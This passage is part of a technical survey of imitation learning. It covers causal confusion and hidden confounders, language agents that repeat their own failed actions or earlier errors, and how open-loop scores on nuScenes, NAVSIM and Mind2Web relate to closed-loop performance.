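*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) deals with influences that are missing from the recordings. The expert knows some of these, such as a target speed. Others, such as gusts of wind, disturb the recorded actions without the expert knowing about them in advance. Plain cloning can learn the effect of the wind as if the expert had intended it, because recent states reflect the same gust.

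Their solution assumes that each disturbance fades within $k$ steps. The history up to $k$ steps ago, $h_{t-k}$, then helps to predict the current situation but has no connection with the current gust. Economists call such a variable an *instrument*. The method looks for a policy $\pi_h$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\right] = 0$$

so that, given the older history, the policy's actions match the recorded ones on average and the disturbance cancels out. In three simulated robot tasks with both kinds of hidden influence, it earned more reward than the other methods, while plain cloning learned nothing useful. Its advantage shrank as $k$ grew from 1 to 20, because older history says less about the present. Shao and colleagues also have to assume that disturbances simply add to the expert's action, and they note that the value of $k$ generally can't be verified.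 They did not test the method on driving.

### Causal confusion and covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues attribute these failures to limited data or a limited model instead of a hidden cause. A state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$ are unconfounded if the action has the same probability whether the state is set by hand or only observed, or $P(a_t \mid do(s_t)) = P(a_t \mid s_t)$. By this definition, they found no true confounder in the tests by de Haan and colleagues.

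In the brake-light example, the recording does contain the image that matters, the first of the 30, in which the pedestrian is ahead, the light is off and the driver brakes. A student that relies on the light gets this image wrong. Its average error stays low because such images are rare in the recording, but the failure becomes apparent when its own driving makes them common.

Suppose that one image in 1,000 shows this situation when the expert drives. A student that doesn't brake might see it in 30 images out of 1,000, so a mistake there counts 30 times as much in use as it did in training. Spencer and colleagues write $C$ for the largest such ratio over all states and show that the expected cost of cloning is limited by

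$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + \min\left(TCu\epsilon,\; T^2\epsilon\right)$$

with $T$, $u$ and $\epsilon$ as in the earlier bounds, and $\epsilon$ measured on the expert's states. If $C$ is moderate, a simulator can show which states the student reaches, and training can give more weight to the expert's examples of those states. No new labels are necessary. If the expert never visits some of them, $C$ is infinite and the student needs an expert it can ask.

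Some of de Haan and colleagues' results fit this account. DAgger overcame the false cue once it had enough labels. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a student in the environment until its behaviour is hard to tell from the expert's, also overcame it. That method learned about equally well with and without the previous action in its input. Both methods train on states that the student reaches, where the cue no longer predicts the right action.

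Both networks had the same demonstrations, and each one's actions affected its later inputs, so covariate shift alone doesn't explain why only one failed. The network that failed had an extra input that made the expert's actions easy to predict. Knowing which input is responsible also makes less demanding remedies possible. The adversarial method, for example, improved cloning without a simulator or new labels. In these experiments, causal confusion is best seen as one way covariate shift does harm, through a specific cue that an experimenter can find and remove.

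Spencer and colleagues agree that a hidden influence, by contrast, can ruin a cloned policy even with unlimited data. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats hidden influences as separate from causal confusion, which concerns variables the student can see. Shift still mattered in that paper's experiment with a simulated recommendation system. A student that lacked some of the expert's information achieved the best possible score when conditions matched the recordings, and did worse as conditions moved away from them.

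The inertia problem may stem partly from missing information, because the scripted driver that Codevilla and colleagues used had information that the student's camera didn't show. If the reason for driving off was sometimes outside the picture, the student's speed may have been the best available clue, and more recordings of the same kind would not have supplied a better one.

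## Language agents that copy their own history or rely on surface cues

A language agent sometimes has good reason to repeat a command, for example to rerun a test after an edit, so repetition alone is not a sign of the copycat problem. An agent can also misuse its history less obviously, by treating its own guess as evidence that the guess was right.

### How a guess becomes evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, trace this mistake to knowledge the expert had but the recordings don't include. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model acts for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although it will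 find the frog half the time.

Something similar could happen in software repair. Suppose a project has five files and the bug is equally likely to be in any of them. The expert, an engineer who knows the project well, opens the right file 90% of the time and each of the other four 2.5% of the time. The recordings show which files she opened but not how she chose them. A student trained on them has no information about where the bug is, so it opens one of the five at random, say file B.

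In the recordings, opening file B is strong evidence that the bug is there, because the engineer had a reason to choose it. The student had no reason, but a model that predicts the next step from everything in the transcript may treat both openings alike. Let $\theta$ be the file with the bug, $a$ the act of opening file B, and $o$ what the file shows. If the student counts its own action as evidence, it calculates

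$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The correct calculation treats the action as an intervention, which the $do$ notation marks:

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the probability that the engineer would open file B if the bug were in $\theta$. It does not belong in the calculation when the student guessed which file to open.

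Suppose that a faulty file looks fine on a first reading 20% of the time and a sound file looks fine 80% of the time. The student reads file B and sees nothing wrong. If it counts its own action as evidence, file B gets a weight of $0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.036$, and the other four files together get $4 \times 0.2 \times 0.025 \times 0.8 = 0.016$. The student therefore gives file B a 69% chance of containing the bug, when the correct figure is 6%.

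| Point in the repair | Chance that the bug is in file B, counting the student's action as evidence | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening a file | 20% | 20% |
| After opening file B | 90% | 20% |
| After reading it and seeing nothing wrong | 69% | 6% |
| After opening it again and seeing the same text | 99% | 6% |

The last row assumes that the engineer chose each file with the same probabilities as the first. The student learned nothing from the second reading but is now almost certain, which makes a third reading more likely.

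Ortega and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated game with five levers. The best lever paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert pulled the best one 60% of the time. They ran each method three times, for 20 pulls per run. When the model counted its own pulls as evidence, two of the three runs settled mostly on a bad lever, and one of those pulled the same bad lever 19 times. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, all three runs moved towards the best lever. Three runs per method can only illustrate the problem, but the repetition also follows from the mathematics.

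The error is small if the student can see what the expert knew. If the bug report names the faulty file, opening that file adds no evidence about where the bug is. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, state more generally that ordinary conditional probabilities give the correct effects of actions when the learner and the demonstrator act on the same observations. In their example of a mismatch, a driver responds to the tail light of the car ahead, but the recordings leave out the light. An agent that learns from its own attempts avoids this problem because it has access to whatever led to its actions.

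This condition suggests that some agents are at greater risk than others. In the software experiments by Li and colleagues, the expert saw only the transcript that the student saw, though a larger model may know more about a popular project. Human engineers often know things about their own code that aren't in any transcript, so imitating them should be riskier.

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles DAgger, with an expert who knows the hidden fact. Demonstrations alone generally can't correct the error without further assumptions about what the expert knew. Shao and colleagues make such assumptions in a framework that covers both this error and the causal confusion in driving, but they tested it on ticket pricing and simulated robots.

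The argument shows how an agent could fail, but it doesn't establish that trained language agents fail this way. Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning might teach a model to rely less on its own guesses.

### Errors planted in the history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's mistakes make further mistakes more likely. They used a very simple task so that poor planning or missing knowledge couldn't explain the result. The prompt contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

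Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so a small, constant chance of error on each turn doesn't fully explain the failures.

Either the longer input or the mistakes in it might have caused the decline. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

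Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*.

Larger models stayed more accurate as the number of turns grew. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But planted errors still lowered their accuracy, so greater size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

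Qwen3 models that developers had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation of the text. The program also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn started more independently of the previous ones. Prompting an ordinary model to write out its steps was not enough, and asking models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results.

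Self-conditioning is related to the copycat problem, but the experiment doesn't show copying. The correct total usually changes every turn, and the researchers measured whether answers were right, not whether they resembled earlier ones. A model might instead treat a run of wrong answers as a sign that the writer is careless, and so continue making mistakes. The writer's reliability would then be the hidden fact, in Ortega and colleagues' terms. The researchers also didn't train the models on expert demonstrations of this task, so the effect may come from general language training.

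Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing records of failed agents. They estimate that failures resembling it make up about 48% of the total in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a test of questions that require research and tools. They based these estimates on written descriptions of what went wrong, such as an agent endlessly rewording a search. The descriptions can't show whether the agent would have succeeded with a cleaner history.

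*Pigeonholing* (2026) found a similar weakness when it placed wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in the histories of seven open-weight models. The models often repeated the wrong answers, and became more likely to do so as the number of planted mistakes grew. The planted answers were chosen at random from the available options, so the models weren't simply returning to answers they already favoured. This is closer to literal copying than the running total is, but answering questions involves no tools or changing environment.

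Mistakes don't always lead to more mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined agents that had recovered from one error without help. They recovered from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type as the first. These agents may have been stronger or had easier tasks, so the figures don't prove that the first recovery helped. However, their histories included a correction, while the artificial histories of wrong totals included none.

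### Repetition loops as copying

The loops that Lauffer and colleagues found in coding agents could be a form of the copycat problem, but they could have other causes.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the effect of the failed command itself by comparing the command's probability before and after it appeared in the transcript. The experiment used six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). One set of tasks used office tools such as a calendar and a contact list, and another required repairing short programs.

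Adding a failed command to the transcript does two things: it gives the model text to copy, and it tells the model that the command did not work. Gumaan separated these effects by also testing a neutral reply that acknowledged the command without reporting success or failure. Let $C$ be the transcript before the command $a$, with $o_{\text{neutral}}$ and $o_{\text{fail}}$ the two possible replies. The effects on the log-probability of repeating the command are then

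$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{neutral}}) - \log \pi(a \mid C)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{message}} = \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{fail}}) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{neutral}})$$

The two terms add up to the total change. If error messages worked as intended, the second term would be negative and large enough to outweigh the first.

Every model became more likely to repeat a failed command. In the office tasks, the average probability of choosing it from four candidate actions rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The presence of the command accounted for 83% of the total effect. The error message slightly encouraged repetition in the office tasks and slightly discouraged it in program repair. A system prompt telling the model not to repeat failed calls made no useful difference, but replacing the exact command with a description of the failure removed 76% of the increase.

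When the program always chose the most probable next token, the six models repeated the command word for word 19% of the time on average, but three models from one family, SmolLM2, accounted for nearly all of the repetition. Two of the other three never repeated the command exactly. A higher probability of repeating a command therefore doesn't always produce a loop.

This is good evidence that small agents copy from their transcripts, but it doesn't show that they learned the habit from demonstrations, as a copycat car does. Language models learn from ordinary writing to continue repeated text, before anyone trains them as agents. An experimenter could test whether cloning adds to the habit by making Gumaan's measurement before and after fine-tuning, using some demonstrations with long runs of similar commands and some without.

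Several rival explanations can also produce loops:

- **Decoding.** A program that always picks the most probable token will give the same action whenever the input is the same. Gumaan found that deleting the failed command and trying again multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because it restored the input that had led to the failure. Those repeats involved no copying, since the command was no longer there to copy.
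- **Long context.** A model may lose track of what it has tried as the transcript grows. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested this in small code models by adding similar amounts of different code to the prompt. The model's own failed program lowered the success rate by 6.1 percentage points, while solved examples from other tasks had no effect. Length was therefore not the cause there, but it may matter more in an 80-turn repair.
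- **Weak models.** A model that can't think of a better command may repeat the last one. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, seeing a failed program hurt models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but the disadvantage disappeared at 7 billion. Within model families, Gumaan also found less copying at larger sizes. These results make it risky to assume that frontier agents loop for the same reason as small ones.

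### Changing one entry in the transcript

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested current models by changing single entries in agents' transcripts, much as Bansal and colleagues erased stop signs from ChauffeurNet's map. They stopped agents partway through a task, saved the transcript and the exact state of the environment, and let another model continue from edited copies. Restoring the environment matters because a coding agent might otherwise check the files and find that they don't match its transcript.

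In the first experiment, an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, had already entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from 319 such points. The researchers measured the share of the next few unfinished entries, usually three, that were correct at the end.

| Transcript given to the model | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Original record of the mistake | 50.1% |
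| Original record plus a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Original record plus a note giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| Record altered to show that the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The model did worse when the altered record showed the correct value in place of the wrong one, though a model that merely copied what it saw should have done better. It may have taken the entry as finished and moved on while the grid still held the wrong value. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the decline was on entries that the researchers had not altered. The correct value also came from a user in one version and from the agent's own action in another, so where the value came from may have mattered as well as whether it was correct.

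Pakhomov and colleagues' second experiment tests repetition more directly. An agent had just changed a database in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications. The researchers kept the agent's command the same but altered the reply to report either success or failure. Separately, they set the database to its state before or after the change.

| Reply in the transcript | Tasks completed if the change was missing | Tasks completed if the change was present |
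|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

False replies caused harm whether they reported success or failure. In some tasks, the command had added a row to the database. Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 3.75% of attempts when the reply correctly reported success, and in 51.25% when it falsely reported failure. Its previous command was the same in both cases, so simple copying can't explain the difference. Claude repeated the command mainly when it had reason to think the first attempt had failed. The failure message also stated that no data had changed, which may have strengthened the effect.

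Some models responded less clearly. For GPT-5.5, the researchers could not establish that the reply affected how often it repeated the request. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, repeated the request in more than half of its attempts, regardless of the reply or the state of the database. A model that copies its own past actions would do this, but so would one that always retries to be safe.

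These experiments suggest a general procedure for testing whether an agent relies on a particular cue:

1. Save the transcript and the environment just before the action of interest.
2. Change one cue, along with any other text that would contradict the change. Prepare a control copy with an irrelevant edit of similar length.
3. Sample many next actions from each copy and compare how often each action occurs.
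4. Let some attempts run to the end, because a different next action may do no harm.
5. Repeat the test at many points in many tasks.

The control is necessary because even a neutral note can affect an agent. On AppWorld, a neutral note raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 6.7 percentage points. The number of samples also matters, because with 100 actions from each copy, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Halving that error takes 400 actions from each copy.

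The same procedure could test Ortega and colleagues' argument. One transcript would show the agent opening a file, and the other would show the program choosing the same file at random and displaying it. If the agent edits the file more often when its own command opened it, the agent is probably treating its choice as evidence. Pakhomov and colleagues did not test this, because they changed what the transcript reported about an action and its result, not who had chosen the action.

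### Shortcuts in screens, tools and task wording

An agent may also rely on cues outside its history. If the "Submit" button is at the bottom right in nearly every demonstration, the agent could learn to click that position instead of looking for the label. It could also learn to call a tool because of its name, or to follow a fixed sequence of steps whenever a request contains a familiar phrase. Such an agent would do well until someone redesigned the page or renamed the tool.

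Sinha, Gumaan and Pakhomov and their colleagues edited histories, not page layouts, tool names or task wording. Their results are therefore not direct evidence that students trained on demonstrations depend on these cues.

The evidence from web tasks is indirect. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined WebVoyager, a widely used set of tasks on real websites. They built a simple agent that only searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of 100 sampled tasks. It solved 22% of a new set of tasks that they designed to be more realistic, including about half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones.

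This shows that many WebVoyager tasks have a shortcut. It doesn't show that trained agents take it, because the researchers designed the search agent to follow that strategy, and the new tasks differed from the old ones in difficulty as well as in the shortcut. But the result suggests how a student might learn to take a shortcut. If an expert solved half of the training tasks through a search engine, a student trained by cloning would learn to do the same and might never learn to use a site's own menus and filters.

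A controlled test would keep the tasks the same and change only the cue. An experimenter could move the button to the top left without changing its label or function, or rename a tool everywhere it appears but keep its description. A student that clicks where the button used to be or stops using the renamed tool has probably learned a shortcut. A lower success rate alone is weaker evidence, because the new layout may be harder to use. Running the expert and the untrained student on both versions would help separate these explanations. If only the trained student gets worse, the demonstrations are the likely cause.

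## Driving scores on recorded data in nuScenes

Benchmarks can also contain shortcuts, as the WebVoyager tasks did for a simple search agent. The best-documented case in driving is nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, each about 20 seconds long. The cars carried cameras and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Researchers use the dataset to test *planners*, policies that predict the path a car should follow.

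### How nuScenes scores a plan

At a chosen moment in a recording, the planner predicts where the car should be at each half-second over the next three seconds. The main score, called the L2 error, is the distance between these positions and the ones the human driver actually reached. In the version that Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, use, the error over $t$ seconds is

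$$L_2(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \hat{p}_i - p_i \rVert, \qquad N = \frac{t}{0.5}$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the $i$-th predicted position and $p_i$ the recorded one. The headline figure is the average of the errors over one, two and three seconds. Positions in the first second count towards all three, so they carry 61% of the total weight, while those in the last second carry 11%. The score therefore depends mostly on the very near future, which a car's present speed largely determines.

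The other usual score is the collision rate. Software places a box the size of the car at each predicted position and checks whether it overlaps a recorded vehicle or pedestrian. The other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner proposes.

Neither score can measure drift that builds up from one plan to the next. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that each prediction starts from the human driver's position, even if the previous prediction was very bad. Suppose a planner veers steadily right, by 20 centimetres over each three-second plan. Its L2 error would be 0.08 metres, far lower than that of any planner discussed below, but a car that followed ten of these plans in a row would be 2 metres off course after half a minute.

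Recovery doesn't register either, as in ChauffeurNet's open-loop test, because the recorded car seldom needs to recover.

### A planner without cameras

Zhai and colleagues at the technology company Baidu tested how much these scores depend on seeing the road. Their three-layer network, with about 283,000 parameters, received only 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

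This network had an average L2 error of 0.29 metres, about 20% lower than the 0.37 metres of VAD-Base, a much larger planner that used cameras as well as the car's speed and acceleration. VAD-Base had a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but that difference amounted to only two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

Zhai and colleagues also added the inputs in stages. With past positions and headings alone, the error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, then velocity to 0.35 and the command to 0.29. The last improvement is partly an artefact, because the command comes from the recorded future. Following common practice, the researchers set it to "turn left" if the car moved more than 2 metres to the left in the next three seconds, so it contains information about the path the model has to predict.

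The collision check was also inaccurate because it divided the road into 0.5-metre squares and treated a square as occupied if an object covered part of it. As a result, about 2% of the human driver's paths counted as collisions, although the car had hit nothing. An error of that size makes a gap of 0.05 percentage points between two planners hard to interpret.

Zhai and colleagues call their network an "impractical toy" that could not drive a real car. Its score is evidence about the test but doesn't by itself show what the larger planners had learned.

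### How much the larger planners used their cameras

To examine that question, Li and colleagues first built a similar network, Ego-MLP, that left out the past positions because a human driver had produced them. It kept the driving command and the car's *ego status*, their term for its velocity, acceleration and yaw angle. They also used a finer grid of 0.1 metres, counted a path as a collision if it hit anything at any point, and added a third score, the share of paths that crossed the edge of the road.

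| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | L2 error (metres) | Collisions | Crossed road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | No | Speed only | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD-Base | Yes | No | 1.25 | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD-Base | Yes | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |

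A rule that keeps going straight had a lower L2 error than either camera-based planner had without ego status. With ego status, the camera-based planners roughly matched Ego-MLP on the two usual scores and were better at staying on the road. This suggests that the cameras were of some use that the usual scores hardly measured.

Earlier comparisons partly hid the role of ego status. The published versions of UniAD and VAD-Base fed it to the part of the network that processes images, even when they did not feed it to the part that plans the path. When Li and colleagues removed it from both parts, UniAD's L2 error rose from 0.66 to 1.03 metres.

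They then changed the inputs of a trained VAD-Base that had ego status. Replacing every camera image with a blank one reduced its object-detection score to zero but raised its L2 error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the reported speed raised the error to 3.19 metres. The weak response to losing all the images is more worrying, since some response to speed is sensible when a car travelling half as fast should end up somewhere else.

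The same planner can use its cameras. When Li and colleagues trained it without ego status, blank images raised the error from 1.25 to 4.33 metres. Access to the car's speed seems to have made the images mostly unnecessary for predicting what the human driver did next.

### A shortcut in the test and in the policy

According to Li and colleagues, 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where keeping the same speed and direction is usually close to correct. The recorded speed also reflects what the human driver saw. If the driver has started to slow down for a red light, a network can predict further slowing without seeing the light. Once a planner controls the car, as in the inertia problem, the speed no longer reflects a human's judgement of the scene. Testing on new recordings can't expose this reliance on speed, because a human was driving in those too.

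Ego-MLP's score shows that a planner can do well on the test without seeing the road. The blank images show that a planner with cameras had learned to rely on them very little. These are separate problems, because a planner could rely heavily on its cameras and still score no better for it on an easy test.

A planner can even score worse on this test after learning a useful skill. Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner to map the lanes around it, which reduced road-edge crossings from 4.26% to 2.60% but raised the L2 error from 0.55 to 0.96 metres. The collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. Because straight roads made up 87% of the evaluation samples, the average collision rate rose.

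Optimising one score can also make driving worse in ways the score doesn't measure. UniAD has an optional final step that moves its planned path away from other vehicles. This step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the share of paths that crossed the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%. A planner can also improve its road-edge score by barely moving. When Li and colleagues set VAD-Base's speed input to zero, it planned to stay almost still and crossed the edge less often than usual.

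### Do better scores predict better driving?

In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues showed in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that two models with the same prediction error could drive very differently. They also found that offline scores were a considerably better guide to driving performance when the validation data and error measure were suitably chosen.

Later work used larger benchmarks. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found no meaningful correlation between planners' distance errors and their closed-loop driving. The planner with the best open-loop score in the 2023 nuPlan planning challenge drove poorly in closed loop.

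Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven newer planners. They tested closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator with traffic that reacts to the car. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. UniAD had the lowest L2 error of the seven, 0.73 metres, and the second-worst driving score, 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the best driving score, 65.89.

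The reported rank correlation between L2 error and driving score is −0.36, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving. The listed scores give a weaker correlation of −0.14. With only seven planners, neither figure rules out a moderate relationship, but the examples show that a ranking based on L2 error can be badly wrong.

Testing on recordings is still useful because it gives the same result every time and uses real images and real traffic, which simulators imitate imperfectly. A closed-loop test in CARLA takes hours per model, and the driving score can vary by about 5 points when only the random seed changes.

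Recorded data can also be more informative if the situations are harder. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five planners, including the camera-free network from Baidu, on scenarios more varied than those in nuScenes. The Baidu network had the largest L2 error and drove worst in closed loop, while UniAD and VAD did well in both tests. This result supports the 2018 finding about the choice of test data, though *DriveE2E* concludes that closed-loop testing remains essential.

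Comparing models of the same design also helps, as in Waymo's scaling experiments. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, compared planners with different sensors, networks and training data.

### NAVSIM and simulated replay

NAVSIM, a benchmark introduced in 2024, keeps the recorded images but no longer asks how close the plan is to the human's path. The planner sees a recorded scene once and produces a four-second plan. A simulator moves the car along this plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Each plan receives a score of

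$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

$NC$ drops if the car causes a collision, and $DAC$ drops if it leaves the drivable area. Either can reduce the whole score to zero. The other terms reward comfort ($C$), progress along the route ($EP$) and keeping a safe time gap before a possible collision ($TTC$).

The NAVSIM score is a much better guide to driving performance than L2 error. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the NAVSIM score and the Bench2Drive driving score. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, and collision avoidance only 0.45, probably because nearly all the planners avoided collisions in at least about 98% of cases.

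The formula penalizes timid driving only lightly. A car that made half the possible progress and was otherwise perfect would score 0.79, and one that never moved could score 0.58. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why SafeDrive, a cautious planner, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, where they argue it lost points for driving too slowly.

Their own data give two reasons to doubt that explanation. Under the Bench2Drive scoring rules used in this comparison, slow driving is reported separately instead of being deducted from the driving score. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than two planners that outranked it on Bench2Drive. The cause of SafeDrive's drop remains unclear.

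NAVSIM also tests only four seconds at a time. Wang and colleagues give the example of a planner that drives slightly too slowly. Over four seconds this barely lowers its score, but on a longer route the planner may miss a green light, wait through the red one and run out of time. Recorded vehicles also can't react, so pulling out sharply in front of one may look safe even when a real driver would have had to brake.

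A second version of NAVSIM partly addresses the first of these problems. It gives the planner follow-up images generated to match the result of its first plan, according to Yang and colleagues. They also report that scores on the original version have become too close to distinguish planners well. For example, EponaV2 and SpanVLA scored 90.4 and 90.3 on the original, but 52.0 and 40.1 on a harder set of scenes called navhard.

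Other simulators let the car drive through a three-dimensional model built from a recorded scene. They render what the cameras would see from the car's new position, so the planner has to deal with the results of its own actions. The surrounding traffic still can't react to the car if it only follows its recorded paths. The rendered images can also contain visible errors, which a planner trained on real images may handle badly.

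In *Lao Siji* (2026), four planners failed in at least half the scenes of a simulator whose images they had never seen, so their results reflected the change of images as much as their driving ability. The ranking also changed, with DrivoR first on the original NAVSIM score but no higher than third on any of the closed-loop benchmarks. The comparison included only six models, two of them trained in one of the simulators, so it doesn't establish a general pattern.

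### Explanations of the gap in 2026

Researchers still report nuScenes scores for new models. The July 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues lists L2 errors for 12 planners built on vision-language models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters and refined after imitation training. Nine have larger errors than the small network from 2023, which had an error of 0.29 metres. Differences in inputs and scoring may affect the comparison, but it gives little reason to infer from these scores that driving has improved. Yang and colleagues treat open-loop scores as secondary evidence. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, an August survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), likewise concludes that distance errors alone are weak evidence of safety.

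Yang and colleagues cite *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) to explain the gap. Zhao, Wang and colleagues took planners trained on recordings, ran them in closed loop, and attributed the gap to *observational domain shift* and *objective mismatch*.

Observational domain shift means that the test images look different from the training images, for example because the planner learned from real cameras and is tested in a game engine. Zhao and colleagues isolated this shift by changing only the images and keeping the sequence of situations fixed. The planners' predictions became much worse. Making the network's internal representation of the new images resemble that of the familiar ones reversed most of the decline. Much of this problem should not arise on a real car with the same cameras as in training.

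Zhao and colleagues consider objective mismatch the larger cause. A planner may predict $H$ steps but carry out only the first $k$ before it looks again and makes a new plan. For a drive of $T$ steps, the quantity that matters is

$$J_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{c=0}^{T/k-1}\gamma^{ck}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{i}\, r(s_{ck+i}, a_{ck+i})\right]$$

Here $c$ counts the plans, $r$ is the reward for each step, and $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. Training on recordings instead scores each plan as if the car would follow it to the end ($k = H$) and other road users wouldn't respond.

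In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the gap widened and the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the drive became longer than the planning horizon $H$. Beyond that horizon, the planner has to plan again from situations its earlier plans created. Without retraining the planners, the team corrected how they ranked candidate plans and varied how often they replanned. Together with the image correction, these changes improved closed-loop performance by up to 22%.

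Covariate shift remains an explanation despite these findings. Zhao and colleagues define the mismatch by comparing a planner trained on states it reaches itself with one trained on the expert's states, so the gap includes both covariate shift and the difference in objectives. Their observational shift is a separate problem because it changes only the images.

Part of the gap may also have a simpler mechanical cause. A plan can end in the right place but contain intermediate positions that the car's controller can't follow smoothly. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) adjusts those positions to make the path physically plausible and leaves the endpoint unchanged. With this adjustment, its entry won a closed-loop driving challenge in HUGSIM, a simulator built from reconstructed recordings.

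## Web and computer-use agents scored on recordings and on live tasks

Developers test agents that operate websites and desktop software either offline, against recorded demonstrations, or online, by letting the agent do the task. Offline scores on the driving dataset nuScenes made planners look better than they were, but web agents' offline success rates have often been far below what the same agents achieve on live websites.

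### Scoring one step at a time

The best-known offline test is Mind2Web, which Deng and colleagues released in 2023. It contains more than 2,000 tasks that people carried out on 137 real websites, with an average of 7.3 actions per task. For each step, the dataset stores the page and the person's action, which may be clicking, typing or choosing from a menu.

The agent sees a recorded page and chooses an element and an operation. The step succeeds only if both match the demonstration, as Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) explain in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*. Researchers average the step scores within each task and then across tasks, so short tasks count as much as long ones. An agent that gets both steps of one task right and 9 of 18 in another scores 75%, although it got only 11 of 20 steps (55%) right.

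The whole task succeeds only if every step does. If an agent has a 90% chance of matching each step, independently of the others, its chance of matching all ten steps of a task is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

or 35%. Real steps are not independent, and tasks vary in length and difficulty, so this is only a rough guide. But it shows how quickly a respectable step score turns into a poor task score.

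The other 65% of tasks count as failures, but some may not be failures in practice. A shopper can often sort a list before or after filtering it, and the recording contains only one order. An offline score of 35% is therefore consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 35%, if every mismatch ruins the task, to 100%, if every mismatch is a valid alternative.

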